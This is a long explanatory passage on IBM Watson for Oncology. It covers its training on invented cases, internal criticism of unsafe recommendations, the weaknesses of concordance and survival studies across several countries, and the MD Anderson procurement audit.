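The mismatch makes sense because Watson's recommendation came from its training by doctors, and a separate search of the medical literature then supplied articles to go with it. An article on the screen was not necessarily the reason for the green rating. Kang had no way to tell whether Memorial Sloan Kettering's trainers had a good reason to give taxanes to some of these patients or Watson had generalised wrongly from other cases.

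IBM had known for years that doctors wanted this information. In 2014, Zauderer, Gucalp and Epstein reported on a pilot with six oncologists from Memorial Sloan Kettering's regional network who had not helped train the system. The oncologists asked for more detail on how it scored and ranked treatments, and the developers said they would provide it.

Later researchers still had to guess at the method. The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera examined a published Indian study of Watson's breast cancer advice and found no example of a recommendation in the main paper. An online appendix showed patient data entering an unspecified machine learning engine as a list of features. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, suggested that Watson for Oncology might essentially be "a statistical classification engine", despite claims that it read text. The 2026 review *Leveraging artificial intelligence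 to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* describes it as a body of expert-selected knowledge with "limited" machine learning. If so, the quiz system's confidence formula may be of little use in explaining how the product gave a treatment a green rating.

### The slides of June and July 2017

The most detailed criticism of the training came from inside IBM. In the summer of 2017, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave two presentations, and much of the division's management received the slides. STAT obtained portions of the slides a year later and reported on them in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). According to the article, Norden said that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect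 treatment recommendations". He also criticised the studies that IBM used to promote the product.

Norden put most of the blame on training. According to his slides of 27 July, one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using synthetic cases, which are invented patients who each represent a type of patient. (STAT's reporters had seen three doctors at the bladder cancer session, so the number evidently varied.) The system's recommendations reflected these specialists' expertise instead of "guidelines or evidence". The slides also give the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. IBM and the hospital chose these numbers "without statistical input".

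A Dutch evaluation gives some sense of how small a training set of 106 cases is. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of Watson on one decision, whether to give chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer that had not spread to distant organs, and if so which drugs. The test needed 190 invented patients to cover the combinations of facts that could change the answer. Watson's trainers had used little more than half as many cases for ovarian cancer as a whole. A learning system can generalise from similar cases, so it doesn't need to see every combination, but a statistician could have estimated how many it would need.

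Norden also found that the hospital's recommendations differed from the NCCN guidelines, the widely used standards of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. According to the slides, some recommendations reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". Yet IBM's 2013 case study had listed those guidelines as a source for Watson's advice.

The departures were probably more common in some cancers than in others. Keikes and colleagues compared Watson's advice with the NCCN guidelines and found no case of it recommending or even suggesting chemotherapy that the guidelines did not support, although the two often ranked the remaining options differently. For the Korean patients, Kim and colleagues found that Watson's green and orange options agreed with the guidelines in 88% or 93% of cases (the paper gives both figures). Both studies concern bowel cancer and versions of the software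 from about the time of the slides, whereas Norden's published example is from lung cancer.

In his slides, Norden also suggested that a joint project with Cota, a company that collects data on how real cancer patients fare, could improve Watson's recommendations. He left IBM in August 2017 to work for Cota, which is a reason for some caution about his proposed solution. There is less reason to doubt his description of the problem, because Memorial Sloan Kettering confirmed the use of synthetic cases when STAT asked.

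### The bleeding patient

Norden's slides included one plainly dangerous recommendation. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab (Avastin) for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. In the United States, bevacizumab carried a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind, that it can cause "severe or fatal hemorrhage" and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

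Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation was part of IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received it. It added that the case showed why testing mattered and why the tool should only supplement a doctor's judgement. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the slides. Fortune (2018) later reported that the allegations were two years old and that no patients were harmed. But the slides were only a year old, and slides that don't mention harm are weaker evidence than a finding that there was none.

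If it was a test, it exposed the error as intended. But IBM was already selling Watson for Oncology at the time, which is less reassuring. We don't know whether hospitals were using the same version, but if they were, a real patient with the same details could have received the same recommendation.

The three-colour system should have been able to handle this patient, since a contraindication such as severe bleeding was supposed to turn an option red. STAT does not report which colour or score accompanied the advice, or explain why Watson gave it. Perhaps the trainers had never written a lung cancer case with severe bleeding. In a formula like the quiz system's, a fact that never appears in training has no learned weight, so adding it to a patient's record would leave the confidence unchanged. A data-entry or software fault could also have produced the advice.

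The Thai study contains a milder example with the same drug. A panel of oncologists compared Watson's green options with the treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had chosen, without knowing which was which. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, the panel rejected Watson's combination of chemotherapy and bevacizumab because of the bleeding risk and the cost. For another, aged 70, they accepted the same combination and rejected the hospital's choice of palliative radiation. Bevacizumab is a normal treatment for some lung cancers, but it is difficult to recognise which patients should not have it.

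### The case for invented patients

Much of the public reaction to STAT's report concerned the invented patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that training had first used historical cases, in 2014, and that IBM then judged synthetic ones more suitable. The main argument for synthetic cases was that cancer treatment changes too quickly for old records. A patient treated five years ago may have received the best drug of the time, but a system that learned from that record would recommend an outdated one. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT in 2017 that one conference presentation had recently changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week.

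The hospital also argued that invented cases let the trainers include a wider range of treatments than its own patients had received. Invented cases can help with rare situations too. If a complication affects one patient in 100, a random sample of 106 real patients has about a one in three chance of containing no examples (0.99^106 ≈ 0.34), but a doctor writing cases can add one. Keikes and colleagues chose invented patients for their evaluation for a similar reason. Unusual cases are scarce in a hospital's records, but doctors are most likely to want advice on them.

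But a doctor can only add the complications that come to mind. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher in biomedical informatics, told STAT he would want some validation that the synthetic data represented anything sensible. Jana Eggers, who ran an AI company, asked why anyone would make up patients "when you have the real people". The speed argument was also weaker in practice than it sounds. Kris admitted that keeping Watson up to date had been a struggle because the team had to add new literature and cases each time. Norden's slides also criticise the system for adapting slowly to new research and guidelines.

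Using invented patients was arguably a smaller problem than how they were labelled. Keikes and colleagues also invented patients, but they took the correct answers from published guidelines, so anyone could check them. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, one or two doctors supplied the answers. Using real patients would have made the cases more realistic, but if the same doctors had rated the treatments, a green rating would still have meant that those doctors preferred the treatment. Even the hospital's treatment records would mostly have shown what its doctors liked to prescribe, unless IBM had linked them to survival or side effects and adjusted for sicker patients often receiving different treatments.

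IBM's public statements gave customers a different impression of the data. A product page dated February 2017 said that Watson analysed patients against "thousands of historical cases". In 2018, John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, told an audience that it had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of biomedical data science, said that customers thought they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital, when they were getting the consensus of a small subset.

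The use of invented patients was public by 2013, though, when *Beyond Jeopardy!* stated that 420 "manufactured" cases and 525 anonymised real ones had trained the first lung cancer models, a total of 945. Memorial Sloan Kettering spoke of starting with 1,500 lung cancer cases that same year, but the slides listed 635 in 2017. The most likely explanation is that IBM dropped the real cases when it switched to synthetic ones, but no source reconciles the three figures.

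### Accurate about the wrong thing

A made-up example shows how much the choice of label can matter. Imagine a hospital outside the United States that runs 1,000 of its own patients through a system like Watson. The green option matches what the trainers would have chosen in 950 cases, or 95%. In 70% of those 950 cases, the trainers' choice also fits the hospital's local guideline, which gives

0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, or 665 patients

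In the other 50 cases, green differs from the trainers' choice, and we can't tell from the example whether it fits the local guideline. The total is 665 if it fits in none of these cases and 715 if it fits in all of them, so green fits the guideline for between 66.5% and 71.5% of patients.

Suppose the system labels each green option "95% confident", meaning a 95% chance that the trainers would agree, and the label is perfectly calibrated. A local doctor who takes it to mean a 95% chance that the option fits the local guideline will be overconfident by 23.5 to 28.5 percentage points.

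Better training of the same kind would not help. Even if the system copied its trainers perfectly, the last 50 patients would get the trainers' choice, which might fit the guideline in all of those cases or in none, so the range would still be 66.5% to 71.5%. Accepting only the most confident advice would not help much either. Among recommendations that match the trainers' choice 99% of the time, between 69.3% and 70.3% would fit the guideline, if the trainers depart from it as often in those cases as in the rest.

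The percentages are invented, but the standards did differ. Keikes and colleagues found that in 69 of their 190 cases (36%), Watson recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline did not support, although the same advice had passed the comparison with the American guidelines. The cases were chosen to cover the branches of a decision tree, not sampled from real patients, so the figure doesn't show what share of Dutch patients would have received such advice. In Bangkok, the panel judged 75 of Watson's 313 green options (24%) unacceptable by the hospital's own standards. In 28 of those 75 comparisons, the panel also rejected the hospital doctors' choice.

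### What confidence could not have caught

As STAT describes them, Norden's slides attribute the bad recommendations largely to training and do not discuss confidence scores. They conclude that the errors raise "serious questions about the process for building content and the underlying technology". The claim that confidence scoring could not have caught the errors is an inference from how the doctors trained the system, and it is stronger for some errors than for others.

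It is strongest where the trainers consistently preferred something that a guideline or the evidence did not support. The training data marked that preference as correct, so a system that learned well would have recommended it with high confidence. More doctors might have helped, because if ten specialists had coloured each case and split six to four, a system could have learned to give lower confidence. With one or two doctors per cancer, the ratings contained very little disagreement to learn from.

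The inference is much weaker where Watson failed to learn what its trainers would have wanted. Probably no oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering would have approved of bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding. A good confidence score could in principle have been low for that patient, particularly if IBM had designed it to fall for cases unlike any in training. Nobody has published the scores for Watson's bad recommendations, so there is no way to tell whether they were lower than the scores for its good ones.

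Norden proposed two ways to improve the training. IBM could add cases until they properly reflected Memorial Sloan Kettering's practice, with statisticians setting the minimum numbers. Or it could start from standard guidelines, adapt them to each location, and label Memorial Sloan Kettering's own approaches as such. In the example above, adding cases would bring the 95% closer to 100% without helping the local doctor. Starting from local guidelines would raise the 70%, because it would change what a green rating predicts.

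STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either proposal. IBM told Fortune that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation", and told STAT that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year, which included national guidelines for cancers ranging from colon to liver. This reply is relevant because the slides could not have covered releases after July 2017, but it does not establish whether the guidelines changed the ratings or only appeared beside them as supporting evidence. In 2021, Suwanvecho and colleagues wrote that Watson for Oncology incorporated the NCCN guidelines and that users could choose to see them in the evidence for each option, but they still gave the training cases as the system's ground truth.

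## Testing the advice against doctors, guidelines and outcomes

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which the system's advice matched what doctors chose. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* counts 26 studies of the system, with concordance rates from 23.2% to 95.83%. The rates differ partly because the studies covered different cancers and countries, but much of the difference depends on what the researchers counted as a match.

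### How a concordance study works

A hospital usually starts with patients whose treatment its tumour board has already chosen. The board, also called a multidisciplinary team, is a group of specialists who meet to decide how to treat cancer patients. Someone enters each patient's details into Watson and notes which treatments it rates green, orange or red. In most studies, a case counts as a match if the board's choice is rated green or orange. Concordance is the share of cases that match.

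IBM's best-known result came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. ecancer's *IBM Watson for Oncology shows high degree of concordance with physician recommendations* (2016) reports that Watson agreed with a board of 12 to 15 oncologists in about 90% of 638 breast cancer cases. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* puts agreement at nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread to distant organs, but only 45% for those that had (metastatic cancers) and 35% for cancers without HER2, a protein that several drugs target.

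Those figures can't all use the same definition. Every cancer is either metastatic or not, so the overall rate has to lie between the two groups' rates of 45% and 80%. Perhaps the 90% included orange options and the group figures included only green ones.

In the full paper, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) reported an overall concordance of 93%, measured after the board had looked again at the cases where it disagreed with Watson. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, say that this second blind review raised concordance from 77% to 93%. If so, about 147 of the 638 cases were mismatches at first, and roughly 100 of them became matches.

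A second look was reasonable because treatment changes and a board might no longer choose what it chose two years earlier. But reviewing only the mismatches can raise the agreement rate and never lower it. If the board had also reconsidered the cases where it had agreed with Watson, some of those would probably have become disagreements.

Enrico Coiera, who criticized the Manipal paper, also noted that the 93% applied to one hospital's doctors, who had extracted the data in the form Watson needed after excluding some patients. Exclusions also matter in a study by Tian and colleagues, which began with 373 gastric cancer patients in Qingdao, China. It dropped 63 because Watson did not cover them and 75 because their records were incomplete. Watson's advice matched the board's for 128 of the remaining 235 patients, or 54.5%. Counting the 63 unsupported patients as failures would lower the rate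 to 128 out of 298, or 43%.

### Counting orange as agreement

The concordance rate can more than double depending on which of Watson's colours count as agreement. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. Watson rated the board's choice green for 27 of them (41.5%) and orange, or "for consideration", for another 30. Counting both colours as agreement raises the rate to 57 out of 65 (87.7%).

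Other studies published both figures. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined 175 patients in Wenzhou, China. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients, and seven of those studies gave a full breakdown by colour.

| Study | Patients | Green only | Green or orange |
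|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, gastric cancer, South Korea | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, colorectal cancer, South Korea | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Mao and colleagues, colorectal cancer, China | 175 | 44.0% | 66.9% |
| Tian and colleagues, gastric cancer, China | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, seven studies with full data | 1,738 | 55.2% | 84.1% |

The four single-hospital studies differ widely in the last column, almost entirely because the doctors' choice was orange more often in some than in others. Their green-only rates are within five percentage points of each other.

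IBM regarded both green and orange options as acceptable treatment, so it is reasonable to count both when a doctor wants to check whether Watson's advice rules out a plan. But a doctor with no specialist to ask would probably start with the green options, and in all four studies these matched the specialists' choices less than half the time.

Counting orange options as matches can also hide real differences in treatment. Choi and colleagues list the reasons for all 38 cases in which the board's choice was not green. In 13 of them, Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation after surgery, while the board chose only S-1, an oral drug that is routine in Korea but not in the United States. In six more, the board chose S-1 alone over Watson's two-drug combination. Only eight of the 65 patients fell outside both green and orange, so at least 11 of these 19 cases must have counted as matches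 in the 87.7%.

The paper says in one place that the board had already chosen the treatments when Watson analysed the cases, but in another that the board referred to Watson's advice when making its final decision. If the second account is right, some of the agreement may have come from Watson's influence on the doctors.

The meta-analysis has the same weaknesses. Its headline agreement rate of 81.52% counts both green and orange options as matches and is based on 1,807 of the 2,463 patients. The paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522 matches, which would be 84.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Green options alone matched for 52.74% of all 2,463 patients. Two reports by the Manipal group supplied 1,000 of the 1,807 patients, so the pooled rate reflects one Indian hospital more than hospitals in general. Agreement was highest for breast cancer, at 89%, and lowest for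 gastric cancer, at 58%.

### When Watson and the doctors disagree

Scientific American reported that a Danish hospital decided not to buy Watson in 2017 after it agreed with doctors about 33% of the time in an unpublished study. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes what is evidently the same test, at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The hospital's oncologists tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. About a third of its advice matched Danish practice, about a third was similar, and the rest was completely different. One doctor called the completely different advice "seriously flawed". Researchers elsewhere might have counted the similar advice as agreement and reported a rate near two-thirds.

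The Danish doctors blamed Watson's reliance on American guidelines and American studies, some of which they considered too weak to use. They may have been right, but a concordance rate can't show whether they were. As Tupasela and Di Nucci point out, Watson and the doctors may agree on the best treatment, in which case the doctors learn nothing new, or on a poor one, in which case the agreement falsely reassures them. When they disagree, either could be right.

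If we know how good the doctors are, concordance does put limits on how good the advice can be. Suppose each patient has one best treatment and the doctors choose it for 80 patients out of 100. If Watson agrees with them in 90 cases, it must be right for between 70 and 90 patients, depending on whether the doctors were right or wrong in the ten cases where they disagree. If it agrees in only 55 cases, it could be right for between 35 and 75. A high rate is therefore mildly reassuring at an excellent hospital, but at a hospital with weak doctors, which has the most to gain from good advice, it would mean that Watson's advice is weak too.

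A concordance rate also counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is. In the Qingdao study, 55 of the 107 mismatches involved patients who received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues consider this combination as safe and effective as the nearest equivalent that Watson did offer, and calculate that adding it would have raised concordance from 54.5% to 77.9%. Zhou and colleagues describe a much more serious mismatch from another Chinese study. A patient with lung cancer also had active tuberculosis, and Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have spread the infection and killed the patient quickly. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

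Agreement was often lowest for the patients whose treatment is hardest to choose. Mao and colleagues found that agreement fell from 87.5% at stage I to 47.1% at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. Lung cancer was an exception in the meta-analysis. Agreement was 63% at stages I to III and 91% at stage IV, though there were few early-stage patients.

### The Dutch test

Keikes and colleagues compared Watson with a written guideline instead of with one group of doctors. Software evaluators normally start by verifying that a system follows its specification. They then validate its output against users' judgement before running a trial of its effect on decisions. Nobody outside IBM could verify Watson, because its rules were not public, so the Dutch team compared it with Oncoguide, a program that presents the Dutch colorectal cancer guideline as decision trees.

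The researchers tested Watson's advice on whether to give chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. To invent 190 patients, they listed every fact that could change the guideline's recommendation and added the facts that Watson required, for a total of 14. They kept three of these the same for every patient, including general fitness, and varied the rest to cover every path through the guideline. Ages, for example, were 45, 60 or 75. They typed everything in by hand, which took ten minutes for the first patient and a minute and a half per patient after about 20.

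For each patient, they scored every possible treatment from −2 to +2 by how closely Watson's category matched the guideline, then added up the scores. They also gave a case a red flag if Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not indicate, and an orange flag if Watson only offered it for consideration. A case that qualified for both got only the red flag.

Against the Dutch guideline, the 69 cases (36%) mentioned earlier had a red flag, another 96 (51%) had an orange flag and 25 (13%) had none. That guideline recommends no chemotherapy at stage I. At stage II, it allows doctors to consider chemotherapy only for high-risk tumours without a genetic feature called microsatellite instability. Against the American NCCN guidelines, no case had a flag.

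Watson gave the same advice for the same 190 patients, so the flags came from the difference between the two countries' guidelines. Keikes and colleagues did not assess which guideline was better. But a Dutch hospital relying on American test results would have had no warning that Watson might suggest months of chemotherapy for patients whose own specialists thought it unnecessary.

The absence of flags is compatible with the internal IBM slides, in which Andrew Norden complained that Memorial Sloan Kettering's recommendations departed from the NCCN guidelines. A flag appears only when Watson offers chemotherapy that the guideline does not indicate, so a case in which Watson left out a suitable treatment, or ranked it too low, has none. Even without flags, scores against the NCCN guidelines ranged from −4 to +12, with a median of +5, compared with a median of +3 against the Dutch guideline.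 The test also covered only one decision in one cancer.

Some evidence supports Norden even in bowel cancer. Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, tested Watson on 250 patients in Shanghai, starting with the same version as the Dutch team. They found that Watson still listed irinotecan as an option after surgery for stage II and III cancer, although neither the NCCN nor the Chinese guidelines recommended the drug for this use outside trials. Perhaps this affected only rectal cancer, which the Dutch test did not include. In Kim and colleagues' study, the Korean doctors' choices agreed with the NCCN guidelines for 67 of 69 patients, a slightly higher rate than Watson's.

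IBM corrected the irinotecan advice in a later version. The Shanghai team sent IBM its explanations for the mismatches, and IBM changed the system while the study was still running, so the study's overall concordance of 91% doesn't describe any one version of Watson. Tupasela and Di Nucci note that many studies don't even give a version number. Keikes and colleagues suggest keeping a set of test patients and regularly running them through the system, so that doctors can learn when the advice has changed for some group of patients. This takes little effort and would work for any system.

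### A blinded comparison in Bangkok

Suwanvecho and colleagues had the hospital's decisions rated alongside Watson's advice, whereas concordance studies treat the hospital's decision as correct. A panel of Bumrungrad International Hospital's own oncologists rated treatments in pairs, one chosen by the hospital's doctors and one of Watson's green options, without knowing which was which. The panel counted a treatment as acceptable if it complied with the hospital's own practice.

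| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments (the panel did not rate these) | 166 |
| Both acceptable, no preference | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the hospital's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the hospital's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the hospital's in 47 (15%). Watson did clearly worse in lung cancer, where the panel rejected only its option in 19 pairs and only the hospital's in four. In breast cancer the counts were close, at 18 and 15. When the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one, it chose Watson's slightly more often. These judgments are much more informative than a concordance rate, because they show that the doctors were sometimes wrong by their own hospital's standards and that Watson was wrong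 more often.

The study, which IBM funded and IBM employees helped to write, has weaknesses that probably make Watson look better than it was. It included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removes a common reason for bad advice abroad. It also counted the 166 treatments on which Watson and the doctors agreed as acceptable, without having the panel rate them. The panel might well have rejected some of these, since it rejected the hospital's own treatment in 47 of the 147 pairs it did rate, or nearly a third. It rejected some because treatments from 2017 and 2018 had gone out of date by the time it met in 2019. For one patient with rectal cancer, it rejected both options for that reason.

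Other features put Watson at a disadvantage. The panel judged treatments by local practice, so it could reject one that was normal in New York. Hiding the source of each recommendation does not remove the hospital's advantage, and an oncologist may recognise a colleague's habits anyway.

The panel rated only green options. If it had also rated the orange ones blind, the study could have shown whether green advice was acceptable more often than orange. None of the studies described here included this simple test of discrimination for Watson's confidence.

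### Agreement and survival

Three Chinese studies measured survival as well as agreement with Watson. Mao and colleagues found that patients whose treatment differed from Watson's advice died at 2.8 times the rate of those whose treatment matched it, though the plausible range was wide, from about 1.3 to more than 6. In the Qingdao study, matched patients survived an average of 30.0 months and the others 16.4 months. Matched patients also lived longer in the Shanghai study.

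Mao and colleagues thought their result "to some extent proved the effectiveness" of Watson. Tian and colleagues wrote that their result further confirmed the safety and effectiveness of using AI. But doctors, not Watson, chose the treatments in these comparisons, and they had reasons for giving some patients something unusual. A frail patient might get milder drugs, and one who could not afford the standard treatment might get a cheaper one. Such patients' treatment is less likely to match Watson's advice, and they are more likely to die early whatever treatment they receive.

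A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Imagine 100 fitter patients, of whom 90% survive three years, and 100 sicker ones, of whom 40% do. Suppose that the choice of treatment makes no difference at all, and that doctors' choices match Watson's for 80 of the fitter patients and 40 of the sicker ones. Survival is then

matched: (80 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4) ÷ 120 = 73%

unmatched: (20 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.4) ÷ 80 = 53%

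The matched patients do 20 percentage points better even though Watson's advice is worth nothing.

Researchers can adjust for such differences if they have measured them. In Qingdao, 21% of matched patients had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the others. After adjusting for stage and two features of the tumour, Tian and colleagues still found that matched patients died at 37% of the rate of the others, so stage alone can't explain the gap. But they didn't adjust for general fitness, other illnesses or money. Within stage IV, there was also no significant difference between the groups.

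The Qingdao figures give another reason for doubt. About half of the unmatched patients received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which the researchers defend as a good treatment. If they are right, a difference in treatment is unlikely to explain why the unmatched patients survived little more than half as long, and something else about those patients must account for much of the gap. Aikemu and colleagues were more careful about their own result and wrote that worse disease and older age had probably played a crucial role.

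Mao and colleagues also built a chart that uses the cancer's stage and location to predict how likely Watson's advice is to match the board's. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking, but the researchers calculated this on the patients they had used to build the chart, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The chart is the closest thing in these studies to a confidence score for Watson's advice, and the researchers suggested that doctors without access to a board could use it to decide when to follow Watson. However, their calculation of the benefit counts agreement as the good outcome. The chart can identify patients for whom Watson's advice would probably match that of specialists, which is useful if the specialists are good, but it was not built to predict who would live longer.

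### IBM's private view of its studies

In a presentation on 26 June 2017, Norden criticised IBM's research on concordance as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". STAT, which obtained the slides, does not report his reasons. He may have had in mind features of the Manipal study, which he co-wrote, such as giving mismatched cases a second chance to match and leaving out some patients.

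He had described it differently in public. *Study*, Fierce Biotech's news report on the Manipal results, reports him as saying that the research was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right, but that the 90% figure validated the system as useful. In mid-2017, IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* promoted more concordance results from India, Thailand and South Korea. Its byline gives the title of deputy chief health officer, which Norden then held. The article included an unflattering result, 49% concordance for certain gastric cancer cases in South Korea, and argued that a second opinion is valuable whether it confirms a doctor's plan or challenges it.

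A concordance rate doesn't measure the value of a second opinion. A system that always agreed with doctors would score 100% and never improve a decision. A Dutch company helping IBM to introduce Watson in the Netherlands told STAT that it wasn't interested in concordance and wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

Norden said in his slides that sophisticated customers would demand "robust prospective evidence" that Watson improved compliance with guidelines, cut costs or raised the quality of care. He thought the system as designed was unlikely to do any of these. He also warned that a rigorous study would be "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best", because IBM was already selling the product.

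A few months later, Scientific American's reprint of STAT's first investigation quoted him rejecting the idea that IBM should have had to run a clinical trial before selling Watson. He said that doctors accept many practices that have never been tested in a randomised trial, and that nobody has run one on parachutes for paratroopers. He called using the best information in medical decisions "a no-brainer".

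The parachute comparison is a bad one, although the point about other medical practices is true and trials are slow and expensive. Almost everybody who jumps from a plane without a parachute dies, so the benefit is obvious without a trial. A cancer patient without Watson still has an oncologist, so any benefit from adding Watson would be much smaller and easy to confuse with differences between patients. The argument also depends on the assumption that Watson supplied the best information, which he had disputed in his own slides.

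Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed, telling STAT that a company should have to prove that such a system is safe and effective before using it on patients. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, gave a commercial explanation for the missing trial: regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one, hospitals were already buying the system, and a disappointing result would have been "really bad news to the whole IBM". Norden's slides suggest that at least one senior person at IBM saw the same risk.

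### What a buyer should ask for, in order

Testing with invented patients is the cheapest way to start. Before signing a contract, a hospital can write cases for every branch of its own guideline, as the Dutch team did, and add dangerous combinations such as severe bleeding or active tuberculosis. It should treat any recommendation that could kill someone as a reason to stop, however good the average score is. It should also rerun the cases after every update.

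Next, the hospital should run the system on its own consecutive patients without showing doctors the advice. This shows how many patients the system can't handle, which the hospital couldn't learn from a study that excluded them. A blinded panel, ideally with some members from outside the hospital, should then rate the system's advice and the doctors' choices, including those that are identical. The panel should agree beforehand on what counts as acceptable and separate harmful errors from differences in preference. If the system attaches a confidence score or a colour to its advice, the panel should rate options at every level so that the hospital can check whether the more confident ones are right more often.

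A study needs many patients to detect rare errors. If one recommendation in 100 were dangerous, a sample of 300 patients would still have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Finding none in 300 patients is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but a hospital that treats thousands of patients a year could still see dozens of dangerous recommendations. Errors at a 1% rate could easily be absent from samples as small as Choi and colleagues' 65 patients or the 31 in Copenhagen.

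Good advice may still not improve decisions, so the hospital also needs a comparison of doctors' decisions with and without the system. The last step is a trial that measures what happens to patients when doctors or clinics are randomly assigned to use the system or work without it. Random assignment makes the two groups likely to contain similar numbers of frail and poor patients, which the survival studies could not ensure. Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, but they can ask the seller for one.

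## Reading the MD Anderson audit for what it covers

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, its own Watson-based treatment adviser, but had not put it into clinical use by September 2016. The University of Texas System, the public body that includes the hospital, then had auditors review the spending. They examined contracts and approvals, not the Advisor's medical advice. Evidence about how well the Advisor worked has to come from its developers, whose published results show that it read some parts of patients' records well and others badly.

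### What the auditors examined

The title of the auditors' report begins *Special Review of Procurement Procedures*, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. CIO, a magazine for technology managers, reports that the auditors reviewed contracting, purchasing and compliance, but not project management or system development. They warned readers not to take their report as "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities of the system". An external consultant was reviewing those separately.

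Some press coverage missed this distinction. Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) blamed "financial and functional woes" for the outcome. The project may well have had functional problems, but a purchasing review could not establish them.

IBM received almost $40 million and the consulting firm PwC more than $21 million. CIO reports that almost all of this was paid without board approval. That may be too strong, because Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a hostile commentary on the project, mentions a $14 million request to the university's Board of Regents and an approval in February 2014. The auditors also looked at six purchases, worth $51.4 million, made without competitive bidding. Two lacked the formal justification for using a single supplier, and someone without authority had signed a change order. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned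 $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) said the hospital had "skirted" the university's purchasing rules.

The auditors directed most of their criticism at Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project until April 2015. They faulted her for signing contracts without authority, ignoring technology policies and paying invoices for services the hospital had not received. In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she called the change order "genuinely a mistake" but rejected the finding about invoices. She said the contractors had delivered, though not exactly what a contract written 18 months earlier had specified, because this was a research project and its goals changed.

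The milestones certainly changed. The Advisor began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood cancers that can turn into leukaemia. The hospital then added five types of leukaemia (after eight months according to CIO, or eighteen according to Dinsmore) and later lung cancer. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, accepted that this had made some of the original contracts moot, but said the incomplete records made it "impossible to determine whether or not the revised milestones were met". So neither the payments nor the missing paperwork shows whether the Advisor worked.

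### "Not ready" for patients

The auditors did record that the system was not in clinical use and that nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. They also noted that IBM had stopped supporting the pilot and demonstration versions on 1 September 2016, and that IBM and the university had agreed the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited its use in treating patients. In *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013), MD Anderson had told patients that its doctors would "soon" be using it.

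A system can be unready because it gives dangerous advice, because nobody has tested it enough, or because nobody maintains it. The auditors' account directly supports only the last reason. MD Anderson had replaced its records system, ClinicStation, with Epic in 2016, and nobody had updated the Advisor to work with Epic. Still, IBM's agreement that the Advisor was unready deserves some weight, since IBM had a financial interest in saying otherwise. Dinsmore quotes a contract term that would have paid IBM about a third of the value the hospital derived from Watson, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, once the system was in full operation.

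Louisa Roberts of IBM Watson Health correctly told BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology". Supporters also made claims that need evidence of their own. The BioWorld article put the Advisor's accuracy at almost 90%, which means little unless we know what was measured. Chin called the project "a success technically", and Ronald DePinho, then the hospital's president and Chin's husband, told employees that it was on hold while they developed a better commercial plan.

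### Chin's three problems

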